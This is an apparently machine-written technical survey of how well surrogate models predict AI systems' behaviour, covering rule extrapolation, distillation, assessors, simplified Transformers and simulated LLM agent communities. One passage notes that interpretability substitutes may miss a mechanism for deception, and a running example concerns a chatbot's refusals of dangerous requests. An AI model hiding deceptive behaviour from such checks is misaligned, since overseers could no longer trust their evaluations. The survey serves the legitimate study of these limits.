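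Reizinger and colleagues experimented with strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding "bb". The researchers call this "rule extrapolation".

They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, on aⁿbⁿ strings (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's). They trained some of these networks further on how to continue prompts that break the rule that all a's come before any b's. The table shows each group's average loss (its prediction error on valid strings) and how often it continued such a prompt so that the whole string had as many a's as b's.

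| Extra training | Loss | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Continuations with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Continuations with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The networks' losses are nearly identical, and valid strings contain no information about what a model does after an invalid opening. No one could have predicted from the losses which networks would follow the rule.

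This argument requires openings with a probability of exactly zero. For inputs that are merely rare, Reizinger and colleagues introduce ε-non-identifiability. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q lacks the property but satisfies

KL(p‖q) ≤ ε.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average difference between the log-probabilities that p and q assign to data drawn from p. If it is tiny, distinguishing p from q takes an enormous sample.

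Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is a polite request for dangerous information. A chatbot refuses 90% of these requests, and a surrogate that matches it on everything else refuses 10%. The divergence is 0.00001 × 1.76, so the expected gap in log-likelihood over 1,000 prompts is 0.018. The expected gap would reach 1.92, the threshold for a 95% interval, after about 110,000 prompts.

Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can assign almost the same probabilities to text and still differ in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a theoretical model known to have this ability and construct a copy that gives a different answer after prompts with n examples. The probability of such prompts in ordinary text falls exponentially as n grows, so a large enough n makes the divergence between the two models arbitrarily small.

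The result is limited, because each copy fails only on prompts with its own number of examples, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would ever produce such a copy. Almost any behaviour confined to rare inputs is ε-non-identifiable by this definition. The result does show that a good fit alone cannot guarantee the behaviour.

The gap between exact and approximate agreement also affects claims about a model's internals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small divergence between their output distributions but very different internal representations.

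Ordinary training still produced rule extrapolation 43.7% of the time. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, tested this by training different types of network on the same strings. After valid prompts, all four networks in the table made the numbers equal every time. The last column gives their best average scores after invalid prompts, where choosing letters at random would score 15%.

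| Network | Loss | Equal numbers after invalid prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% |

The Transformer extrapolated best despite having the highest loss. But it did worse than the LSTM on simpler languages that require an even number of a's, even after valid prompts.

Mészáros and colleagues also describe an ideal learner that gives more weight to simpler explanations. For prompts that the training data exclude, the learner's predictions depend on those weights no matter how much data it receives. The weights therefore play the same role as a ridge penalty on redundant coefficients.

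Training a network surrogate several times and comparing the copies can underestimate its uncertainty. Copies of one design share its inductive biases, so they can make very similar predictions on an unfamiliar input even when another design that fits the data equally well would predict something different. The scores of the five Mamba networks had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, but their average was less than half the Transformer's.

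## How well have surrogates predicted AI behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Surrogates have generally predicted AI systems' behaviour well on inputs like those used for fitting and less well on other inputs. Their accuracy falls only a little when a prompt is slightly altered, but falls more on a new benchmark or programming language. Prediction is hardest on inputs where two rules that agreed throughout the fitting data give opposite answers.

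A surrogate may fail because of non-identifiability, misspecification, too little data, or a fitting procedure that did not find the best parameter values. These causes need different remedies, but a low fidelity score does not distinguish between them, and only some experiments include the extra comparisons needed to identify the cause.

### Small changes to a prompt

The most favourable results come from tests that stay close to a single prompt. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used cheap language models to explain expensive ones. Their explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, need a model's answers to many altered versions of each prompt. With 1,000 versions per prompt, explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. Liu and colleagues therefore sent the altered prompts to a cheaper model, fitted each explanation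 to its answers, and measured how well it predicted the expensive model's answers.

One study used cheap language models to explain the behaviour of expensive ones. Across 12 models, on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and short answers, it reports over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost. Part of this success comes from screening. Before using a cheap model on a task, the researchers tested on up to 50 inputs whether its explanations were at least 90% as faithful as the expensive model's own. They also excluded every prompt on which the two models gave different answers. Anyone can repeat these checks, which makes the method safer to use. But the 90% figure applies only to models and prompts that passed, and only to small changes to each prompt.

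*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that on HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of common sense, small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing made predictions that correlated highly with a large model's. A small model can therefore provide information about a large one without being good at the task, although the strength of the correlation depended on the test.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

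Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is a behavioural surrogate for the teacher, and it is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. Its outputs can differ from the teacher's even on new inputs of the same kind as the fitting data.

*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that small image classifiers (students) could not imitate large ones (teachers) well, and concluded that the students lacked the capacity, which is a form of misspecification. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested this explanation by giving some students the same architecture as their teachers. These students could match their teachers perfectly by having the same weights.

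On handwritten digits, distilled student models agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even when Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the distillation data. The students were large enough to match their teachers, so their size could not explain the disagreement.

They next considered non-identifiability, the possibility that many different students could match the teacher on the distillation images but not on others. If so, more varied images should help. With a teacher of five networks, the best way of varying the images raised test agreement only from 84.5% to 86%. In a separate experiment, using photographs the teacher had never seen also left agreement at about 85%.

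The remaining explanation was that training had failed to find good weights. If so, the student would disagree with its teacher even on the images used for distillation, and it did. For a smaller network with the same design as its teacher, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended at a poor solution when the student started 25% of the way to the teacher's weights, but agreement was nearly 100% when it started 37.5% of the way.

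This is good evidence that the search was the main obstacle, but the choice of data also mattered. When Stanton and colleagues combined several ways of altering the images, the student matched its teacher less often on the distillation images than it did with the other methods. On the test images, however, it matched more often than it did with some of them. More varied images give the student more information about the teacher, but they also make the search harder. If a surrogate fails on new inputs, researchers should therefore first check how well it matches the record it was fitted to.

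Stanton and colleagues also found that agreement scores should be compared with a baseline. A student trained to imitate one teacher often agreed with a different teacher almost as well as that teacher's own student did, because all the models classified many images correctly. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs. A surrogate of an accurate AI system may likewise have a high agreement score only because both usually get the answer right.

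A later study of language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), found only weak correlations between how closely students imitated their teachers and how well they performed. On two sets of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to do worse.

### Predicting when a language model will succeed

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) defines an assessor as a separate system that predicts another system's scores. An assessor is a narrow kind of surrogate, since it predicts whether an LLM will answer a question correctly but not what the answer will be. Kadavath and colleagues tested language models in this role in 2022 and reported that the predictions did not generalise to unfamiliar kinds of input.

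Assessors can do well on familiar kinds of question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gave each question 19 ratings of what it demands, and trained an assessor on these ratings for each of 15 LLMs. On new questions from the same collection as the training questions, the assessors ranked successes above failures with an average C statistic of about 0.84 (0.88 for GPT-4o), and their predicted chances of success were close to the actual success rates.

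*PredictaBoard* (2025) used a larger shift, training assessors on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, and testing them on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The assessors did worse on BBH, and the best combinations of LLM and assessor differed from those on MMLU-Pro. An assessor chosen for its score on exam questions might therefore be a poor choice for reasoning tasks.

Such a drop could have several causes. One is non-identifiability. If the longer exam questions also require more steps of reasoning, an assessor could fit the exam results equally well by relying on length or on the number of steps, but the two versions would make different predictions about a short puzzle that takes many steps. Another is misspecification, where the LLM fails at puzzles for a reason that the assessor's inputs do not describe. Comparing scores on two benchmarks cannot distinguish between these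 causes.

Good performance may not carry over even within one dataset. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested LLMs on estimating probabilities for fields of the same dataset and found that performance varied greatly between fields. According to the paper, an LLM used to simulate people may therefore predict the recorded fields well but fail on the new field of interest. The immediate problem here is missing data, because results for the recorded fields do little to determine performance on the new one.

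*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether an LLM would solve mathematics and programming problems from its internal activations before it began to answer. The difficulty reflected in those activations differed from human judgements of difficulty and varied with how the LLM generated its answers. An assessor trained under one generation setting may therefore be wrong about the same questions under another.

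Some predictions of failure contain almost no information, even though they appear excellent. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) predicted the errors of seven LLMs on five datasets of idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. Their predictors used the probabilities each LLM assigned to the words of the prompt. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors the predictor detects.

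Predictors of a one-billion-parameter Llama model's errors had an F1 score of 98.9 on one dataset with nearly every set of features, including the simplest baselines. Predicting an error on every prompt would also give 98.9 if the model were wrong 97.8% of the time, so the score probably reflects the model's error rate rather than the predictors' ability to tell errors from correct answers.

The opposite happened with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A logistic regression using features of the whole sentence scored below 1 on four of the five datasets. If this larger model made few errors, the predictor had few examples of them to learn from. But the logistic formula was probably also too simple, because a small neural network with the same features and data scored between 6 and 34 on those four datasets.

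### Simplified copies of Transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, compared small Transformers with simplified copies of the same networks. Making these copies requires access to the network's internals, so they are not ordinary behavioural surrogates. They also keep most of the original network unchanged, so they should match its behaviour more easily than a model fitted from scratch would.

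The main experiment used sequences of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The networks had two layers. The first calculated how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the matching bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention, the step that determines which earlier positions influence a prediction. At each position, the network compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key for every earlier position, and gives more weight to keys that match the query better. They tried three simplifications:

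- **Singular value decomposition** finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training sequences. The copy keeps only the leading few directions, called singular vectors.
- **Clustering** sorts the keys and queries from those sequences into groups. The copy replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention** gives all the weight to the best-matching key. It does not use any data.

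The researchers then compared the copies with the originals on three kinds of sequence. The familiar sequences had the same arrangements of opening and closing brackets as the training data but different bracket types.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Copies made by decomposition or clustering | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | 100% | Close match | Close match |
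| New arrangements | Nearly 100% | Worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A copy made by decomposition with only four directions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original remained almost perfectly accurate. A researcher who trusted this copy would have underestimated how well the original generalised. A copy with eight directions was misleading in the same way at depths of 11 and 12, where it did poorly but the original often succeeded.

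The simplified keys and queries captured coarse features, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. Suppose a key's first number is 3 at every odd depth, and its second is 0.2 at depth 9 and −0.2 at depth 11. Dropping the second number makes these two depths indistinguishable. If the familiar sequences rarely require telling them apart, the copy will match the original on nearly all of them. Like a sloppy direction of a fitted surrogate, the dropped number can hardly matter for the recorded data and still determine the answer for a new input.

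Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The 1,000 training sequences may have lacked the features needed to predict behaviour on unfamiliar sequences. Or the features may have been present but weak, so the method discarded them in favour of stronger ones, in which case a copy with so few directions would be misspecified. Repeating the simplification with deeper sequences included would help separate these explanations, because any remaining gap would be evidence of misspecification. Friedman and colleagues expect that such data would narrow the gap in some cases.

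The one-hot copy's errors have a clearer cause, which is misspecification. The copy involves no fitting, so its errors cannot be due to non-identifiability or a shortage of data. In deeply nested sequences, the original gave more weight to other brackets even when the best-matching key was the right one. The copy ignored those brackets, so it made fewer mistakes than the original. This difference was not apparent on new arrangements, where the copy closely matched the original.

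Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on Java, then used decomposition to simplify one attention head at a time (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer). They counted how often the prediction stayed the same when the original network was right. The simplified and original networks agreed consistently more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go.

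The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which the network may be able to predict from nearby text. Deeper nesting affected the copies in the other task but produced no clear gap in Java functions, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

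These networks were small, but the problem remains for large models, which researchers now study through sparse autoencoders. These reconstruct a model's internal activations from a limited number of active features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the fidelity of such substitutes as an open problem. They point out that finding no mechanism for deception in a substitute does not show that the original has none. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

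### Networks that follow different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid string had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, so familiar inputs could not show which rule a network would follow on other strings.

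Li and colleagues then tested strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most. A third, smaller group judged each string by its first bracket alone. These networks could not have used this first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones.

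If a researcher fitted a surrogate to one network's answers on familiar strings, a counting rule and a nesting rule would each match at least 99% of the answers but contradict each other on all of the new strings. Collecting answers on more of the familiar kind of string would not resolve this non-identifiability. Machine-learning researchers call a training task underspecified when networks can do it equally well but behave differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already reported in 2020 that language models with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalised.

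Behaviour on familiar strings could not distinguish the two rules, but some networks had attention heads that, on those strings, separated the positions where the nesting rule was broken from the rest. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 language models that turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary verb gave the same result. An attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary predicted which rule a model would apply when the results differed.

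The heads did not necessarily cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier positions, networks with one common type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule more closely than before. Across all the networks, this reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so anyone testing only on those strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. In language models, by contrast, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one.

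Li and colleagues could link the attention heads to the rules because they had hundreds of networks and knew how each behaved on the unfamiliar strings. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models. The operator of a single chatbot has no such population to compare it with, so the operator could not tell from an unusual attention pattern alone how the chatbot treats polite requests for dangerous information.

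## Does a surrogate that predicts single steps also predict long runs?

A surrogate that predicts single steps well may still predict long runs badly. In a one-step test, a researcher gives the surrogate a recorded state of the target system and compares its prediction with what happened next. In a rollout, the surrogate receives only the starting state, and each prediction becomes the next input. A mistake at one step therefore changes the inputs that follow. Even when the rollout starts from an ordinary state, these inputs can become out-of-distribution, including states that the target system never reached in the record.

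### How errors build up

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin uses a standard inequality to describe how errors accumulate. Let eₜ be the gap between the real state and the surrogate's state at step t. Suppose that the surrogate's next prediction is off by at most ε when it starts from the real state, and that one step of the surrogate multiplies the gap between any two states by at most L. Then

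eₜ₊₁ ≤ ε + L eₜ,

because the new gap consists of a fresh error and whatever remains of the old one. If the surrogate starts from the correct state, the gap after T steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

When L is below 1, the dynamics are contracting, so old errors fade and the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − L). When L is exactly 1, the dynamics are neutral and the limit on the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps. When L is above 1, the dynamics are expanding and the limit grows exponentially. Suppose a surrogate forecasts a community's average opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, with a one-step error of at most 0.01.

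| Dynamics | Largest error after 5 steps | Largest error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting (L = 0.8) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Neutral (L = 1) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Expanding (L = 1.2) | 0.07 | 1.87 |

Two averages on this scale can differ by at most 2, so after 20 expanding steps the inequality rules out almost nothing. But it describes the worst case, and the real error may be much smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel.

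The same system can amplify small errors in some states and shrink them in others. De Marzo, Castellano and García proposed a rule for LLM agents that tend to adopt the majority opinion, and Itkin fitted it to six LLMs. If the average opinion is m, the expected average in the next round is tanh(βm), where β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. With β = 1.5, an average of 0.02 grows to 0.45 in eight rounds and settles at 0.86, while an average of −0.02 settles at −0.86. A surrogate that misjudges a nearly even split by 0.04 could therefore predict a consensus on the wrong side. Near consensus, the same error would soon disappear, because each round shrinks a small error to about 40% of its size.

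Contraction may explain why some surrogates stay accurate over many steps. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, trained a small neural network to imitate how LLM agents change their opinions after hearing from an influential agent. In a community of 10,000 agents, the network replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the LLM's decisions. The shares of agents who agreed, disagreed or were neutral followed similar curves at every level, though Guan and colleagues describe the match only as qualitative. In separate runs of 5,000 rounds, the shares settled into a narrow range, as one would expect if errors faded.

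### Forecasting communities of agents

El and colleagues ran a much more detailed test of the opinion rule whose three couplings are redundant. They simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents, running each combination of four language models, 60 questions and ten networks four times. In each of eight rounds, every agent read the latest messages from its friendly and unfriendly neighbours and answered a two-option question five times. It took the majority answer as its opinion and wrote a short message giving one reason. The fitted rule uses the neighbours' opinions but not the text of their messages. It calculates an agent's own leaning from numerical representations of the question and the agent's persona.

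Agents rarely changed their opinions, so a rule that always predicted no change would have high ordinary accuracy. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which they averaged over four groups of observed transitions, defined by whether the agent changed its opinion and which opinion it held next. Always predicting no change scores 50% on this measure in one-step tests, because it gets every unchanged opinion right and every changed one wrong.

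On held-out questions, the three-coupling rule scored 75% to 86% for single steps and 61% to 77% in rollouts. The table compares it with a mean-field rule, in which each agent responds to the average opinion of the whole community instead of to its neighbours. All scores are for random networks absent from the fitting data.

| Language model and questions | Three couplings, one step | Mean field, one step | Three couplings, rollout | Mean field, rollout |
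|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, subjective | 86.3 | 59.2 | 77.2 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, subjective | 75.1 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, subjective | 78.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, subjective | 80.8 | 53.6 | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, objective | 85.0 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, objective | 80.8 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, objective | 85.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
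| Llama-3.1-8B, objective | 76.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The three-coupling rule leads by 7 to 27 points on single steps. In rollouts, its lead shrinks in every row and is less than half a point for Gemma and Llama on objective questions. In those two cases, knowing who talks to whom clearly helped predict an agent's next opinion but hardly helped predict the whole run.

El and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini's rule on three families of network absent from the fitting data. Across these and the random networks, one-step scores ranged from 85.0% to 97.8% and rollout scores from 59.7% to 89.3%. This is good evidence that the rule generalises to new networks, but the one-step scores poorly predicted where its rollouts would score highest. On objective questions, the rule predicted single steps better on triangular lattices than on random networks (88.1% against 85.0%), but its rollouts were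 worse (59.7% against 65.9%).

Some of the error in rollouts is unavoidable because the agents' answers are partly random, and repeats with the same personas, network and question often ended differently. El and colleagues therefore also compared how often five kinds of outcome occurred, such as a lasting majority or a switch from one majority to the other. The simulated shares differed from the real ones by an average of about three percentage points on objective questions and five on subjective ones. Simulated agents changed their answers too often, but these errors largely cancelled out in the group totals. El and colleagues point out that a simulation can get the mix of outcomes right and still predict the wrong outcome for a given community.

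The communities in these tests used fairly small language models. In another experiment with 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rule scored 80% to 82% on single steps and 67% to 70% in rollouts.

### Better single steps, worse group forecasts

A September 2026 preprint by Itkin reanalyses 9,455 of the communities from these experiments. Itkin is an independent researcher and the sole author of both preprints discussed here. The reanalysis compares simple logistic rules that use different information about an agent's surroundings. Its main rules do not use the question or the persona, so their errors are not evidence against El and colleagues' fuller model.

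Itkin scored one-step predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule gave to the opinion an agent adopted. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For group forecasts, Itkin ran each rule 200 times from every starting state and averaged the results. The trajectory error is the average gap between the predicted and observed mean opinion over the eight rounds, with opinions measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

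On new questions, adding the numbers and opinions of an agent's neighbours to a rule that already used the community's average reduced the loss by 0.152 nats and the trajectory error by 0.032 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.047). Adding past opinions then reduced the loss by another 0.0116 nats, which raises the typical probability of the observed opinion by about 1.2%. The trajectory error did not improve, with an estimated change of +0.0005 (interval −0.005 to +0.007).

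In one case the two measures moved in opposite directions. The table shows the results for Llama on subjective questions, when both the questions and the networks were new.

| Information the rule used | One-step loss | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own current and initial opinions, and the round number | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, and the community's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
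| The same, and the neighbours' numbers and opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

In one case, the rule with the best one-step predictions made the worst group forecasts. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because the reversal was clear, and it is not typical. Adding neighbour information reduced the trajectory error in 14 of the 16 settings, although in most of them the change was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

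The reversal can occur because the measures test different things. One-step loss scores each agent separately, starting from states the real community reached, while trajectory error scores a single group average, starting from states the surrogate itself produced. Small errors in the same direction across many agents can have little effect on the loss but steadily move the average.

Suppose half the agents in a community always answer +1 and the other half always answer −1, so the average is always zero. A rule that gives every agent a 50% chance of each answer has a loss of 0.69 nats, but it correctly forecasts an average of zero. A rule that uses each agent's current opinion, giving agents at +1 a 99% chance of staying there and agents at −1 a 90% chance, has a loss of only 0.06 nats. In a rollout, however, its agents are ten times as likely to leave −1 as to leave +1, so the predicted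 average rises to 0.09 after one round, 0.50 after eight, and eventually 0.82. These dynamics are contracting, with L = 0.89, so the error is bounded, but the bound is large because the one-step errors all push the average in the same direction.

Itkin also gives a general inequality. Let O be any group quantity with a range of R, such as the average opinion in the final round, for which R = 2. The surrogate's error in the expected value of O is at most

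R√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and simulated runs. If the agents' choices within each round are independent, D is the sum over all agents and rounds of the surrogate's excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a perfect predictor. For 32 agents and eight rounds, an excess of only 0.01 nats per prediction gives D = 2.56 and a limit of 2.26, which is larger than the biggest possible error. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require an excess of about 0.00002 nats. Better one-step predictions lower this limit, but the actual error below it can still rise.

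### Ambiguities that appear only in long runs

Short training runs can also leave long forecasts undetermined. In some of Itkin's new experiments, the fitting data covered only three rounds. The surrogates' inputs included each agent's initial opinion and its opinion two rounds before the latest one. When the record did not go back that far, Itkin used the initial opinion instead. The two inputs were therefore identical throughout the fitting data, so the data determined only the sum of their coefficients.

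The initial and lagged opinions can first differ when the surrogate predicts the fourth round. Suppose an agent starts at +1 and switches to −1 in the first round, and all the other terms in the rule are zero. If the initial opinion has a coefficient of 1 and the lagged opinion has 0, the rule predicts a 73% chance of a +1 opinion in the fourth round. If the coefficients are swapped, it predicts 27%. Itkin does not claim that this ambiguity explains the errors in the group forecasts, and longer training runs could remove the ambiguity.

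The effect of past opinions on group forecasts was inconsistent. In a test on 20 new statements, adding past opinions to rules fitted on older questions made group forecasts worse for a Gemma model and better for a Qwen model. Itkin then fixed the rules and the analysis before collecting data on 24 more statements, and this second test confirmed neither effect for forecasts from the starting state. Past opinions did reduce the squared error of the Qwen forecasts by about 12% when the surrogate was given three real rounds first.

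Even then, a much simpler rule did better than one of the network-based rules. Its two parameters, the chance of a +1 opinion after +1 and the chance after −1, were estimated from the three observed rounds. Its squared error for Qwen was 0.014, compared with 0.144 for a rule that included neighbours' opinions and used the same three rounds to adjust its intercept. Comparing only the network-based rules with one another would not have revealed this.

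### Larger populations

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* examines when a population can be replaced by its average. According to Itkin, this depends on what each agent perceives. If every agent responds to the same number, such as the inflation rate, their random differences average out, and the error from using the average falls in proportion to 1/√N for a population of N agents.

If agents perceive different numbers, the error may stop falling as more agents are added. When members of a community share a mistaken impression, adding members does not average it out, and only adding communities reduces the error. Independent mistakes can also leave a permanent error if the agents' response is curved. Suppose households work with probability s(z), and the true signal is z = 2, but half of them perceive 1 and half perceive 3. A household that perceives the average signal, 2, works 88% of the time,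 but the actual average across households is 84%, and adding more households does not close that gap.

Itkin tested this with the twelve-parameter household surrogate. After fitting its work and consumption formulas to DeepSeek's decisions, Itkin gave simulated households independent errors in what they perceived. The consumption formula was almost straight over the relevant range, and its error kept falling as the population grew. The work formula was strongly curved, and its error stayed at about 0.018 from 100 households to 3,200. Itkin had predicted that this error would fall, and worked out the role of curvature afterwards. The simulated households followed the fitted formulas, so the experiment tests the effect of averaging, not whether the formulas would predict a large society of real LLM agents.

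### Matching an economy's statistics

A rollout can also reproduce a well-known pattern for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour. EconAgent, the LLM economy that Itkin imitated, reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a published correlation of −0.918. But output in EconAgent is almost exactly a linear function of the number of households that work. When Itkin replaced the agents with households that worked or not by coin toss, the correlation was −0.998. Reproducing Okun's law in this economy is therefore no evidence that a surrogate's behavioural parameters are right.

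The Phillips curve, a negative relation between unemployment and inflation, is more informative. EconAgent's published correlation is −0.619. Itkin fitted the surrogate to a policy in which households work more when prices rise, and the simulated economy gave −0.569, although the fit had not used this statistic. A policy without that link gave almost no correlation. Itkin also varied the strength of three possible mechanisms:

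- Work that responds to prices could produce correlations down to −0.80.
- Changes in consumption could reach only about −0.43.
- Work that responds to employment produced a correlation of the wrong sign.

Within this model, the published value therefore rules out the second and third mechanisms acting alone. A weaker correlation could fit either of the first two, but Itkin shows that another statistic, such as whether consumption rises or falls with unemployment, would then distinguish them. In simulations of the same kind, the correlation also strengthened with the number of households, from −0.29 with 20 to −0.86 with 500, so a match at one size might not hold at another.

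### Influence from one neighbour and from a group

A parameter measured precisely in one setting can give the wrong forecast in another. For example, *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (June 2026) estimates a coupling that is 0 if an LLM ignores a neighbour's opinion and 1 if it adopts that opinion completely. For a single neighbour who gave only a number, the 95% intervals were less than 0.025 wide. In a standard model of social influence, a higher coupling should bring a group closer to consensus.

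The study then placed six agents in a written discussion, and the results were the opposite. It also measured how strongly a whole group influences an agent by showing the agent written opinions that differed from its own.

| Language model | Influence of one neighbour | Pull of a group | Result of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | Stayed divided |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | Stayed divided |
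| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | Stayed divided |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Converged |
| Claude | 0.15 | 0.22 | Converged |

The group measure correctly separated the two outcomes. Across 16 language models, a stronger group pull was associated with a smaller final spread of opinions (r = −0.70, p = 0.008). The groups had only six to ten agents, and at least one model, Mixtral-8x22B, was a clear exception.

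The two measurements differ in both format and number of neighbours. When the neighbours gave only numbers, a group of five influenced the models that had moved least about three times as much as one neighbour did, so the reversal is not simply an effect of group size. Format cannot explain all of the reversal either, because DeepSeek moved towards a single neighbour's written argument but hardly responded to a group's written opinions.

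That combination is hard to reconcile with any rule that adds up the neighbours' influences, as El and colleagues' rule does. Under such a rule, an agent that moves towards one neighbour must also move towards several neighbours who agree. A surrogate of this form would be misspecified for DeepSeek in these discussions, even if its coefficient were measured precisely. Across 15 models, the negative relation between the two measures is only suggestive evidence against adding influences, since it could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). El and colleagues' rule also predicted single steps well in communities that exchanged written messages, so adding influences may work for some models and tasks but not others.

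Group size can change a parameter even when the format stays the same. When Itkin showed LLMs lists of other agents' opinions, GPT-4o's tendency to follow a slight majority (β in the tanh rule) weakened as the lists grew longer. Itkin estimates that β would fall below 1, the level needed for consensus, at around 900 agents. A surrogate fitted to small groups would miss this change. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 at every list length. GPT-4o's β stopped falling when Itkin added a count of each opinion to the prompt, which suggests that it had trouble reading a slight majority from a long list.

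## Which further queries or changes to the model resolve the ambiguity?

New queries are usually the best remedy, because researchers can easily give an AI system almost any input. But they help only if the parameter settings that fit the existing data predict different responses to the new inputs. When no available input could distinguish two settings, researchers have to change the surrogate by fixing, combining or removing parameters. This makes the parameter estimates unique, but they may still be wrong.

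### Choosing new prompts

The operator wants to predict how the chatbot treats polite requests for dangerous information, rated (1, −1). With the 1,000 logged prompts, the predicted log-odds of refusal have a standard deviation of 0.64. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would double the information about every parameter and reduce the standard deviation to 0.64/√2 = 0.45.

Alternatively, the operator could write 100 polite requests for dangerous information. If the chatbot refuses about half of them, each adds 0.25 to the information about this prediction, or 25 in total. The log already contains 1/0.404 = 2.5. The variance falls to 1/(2.5 + 25) = 0.036, a standard deviation of 0.19. For a predicted refusal rate of 50%, the 95% range narrows from 22–78% to 41–59%. Narrowing it this much with prompts like those in the log would take about 10,000 prompts.

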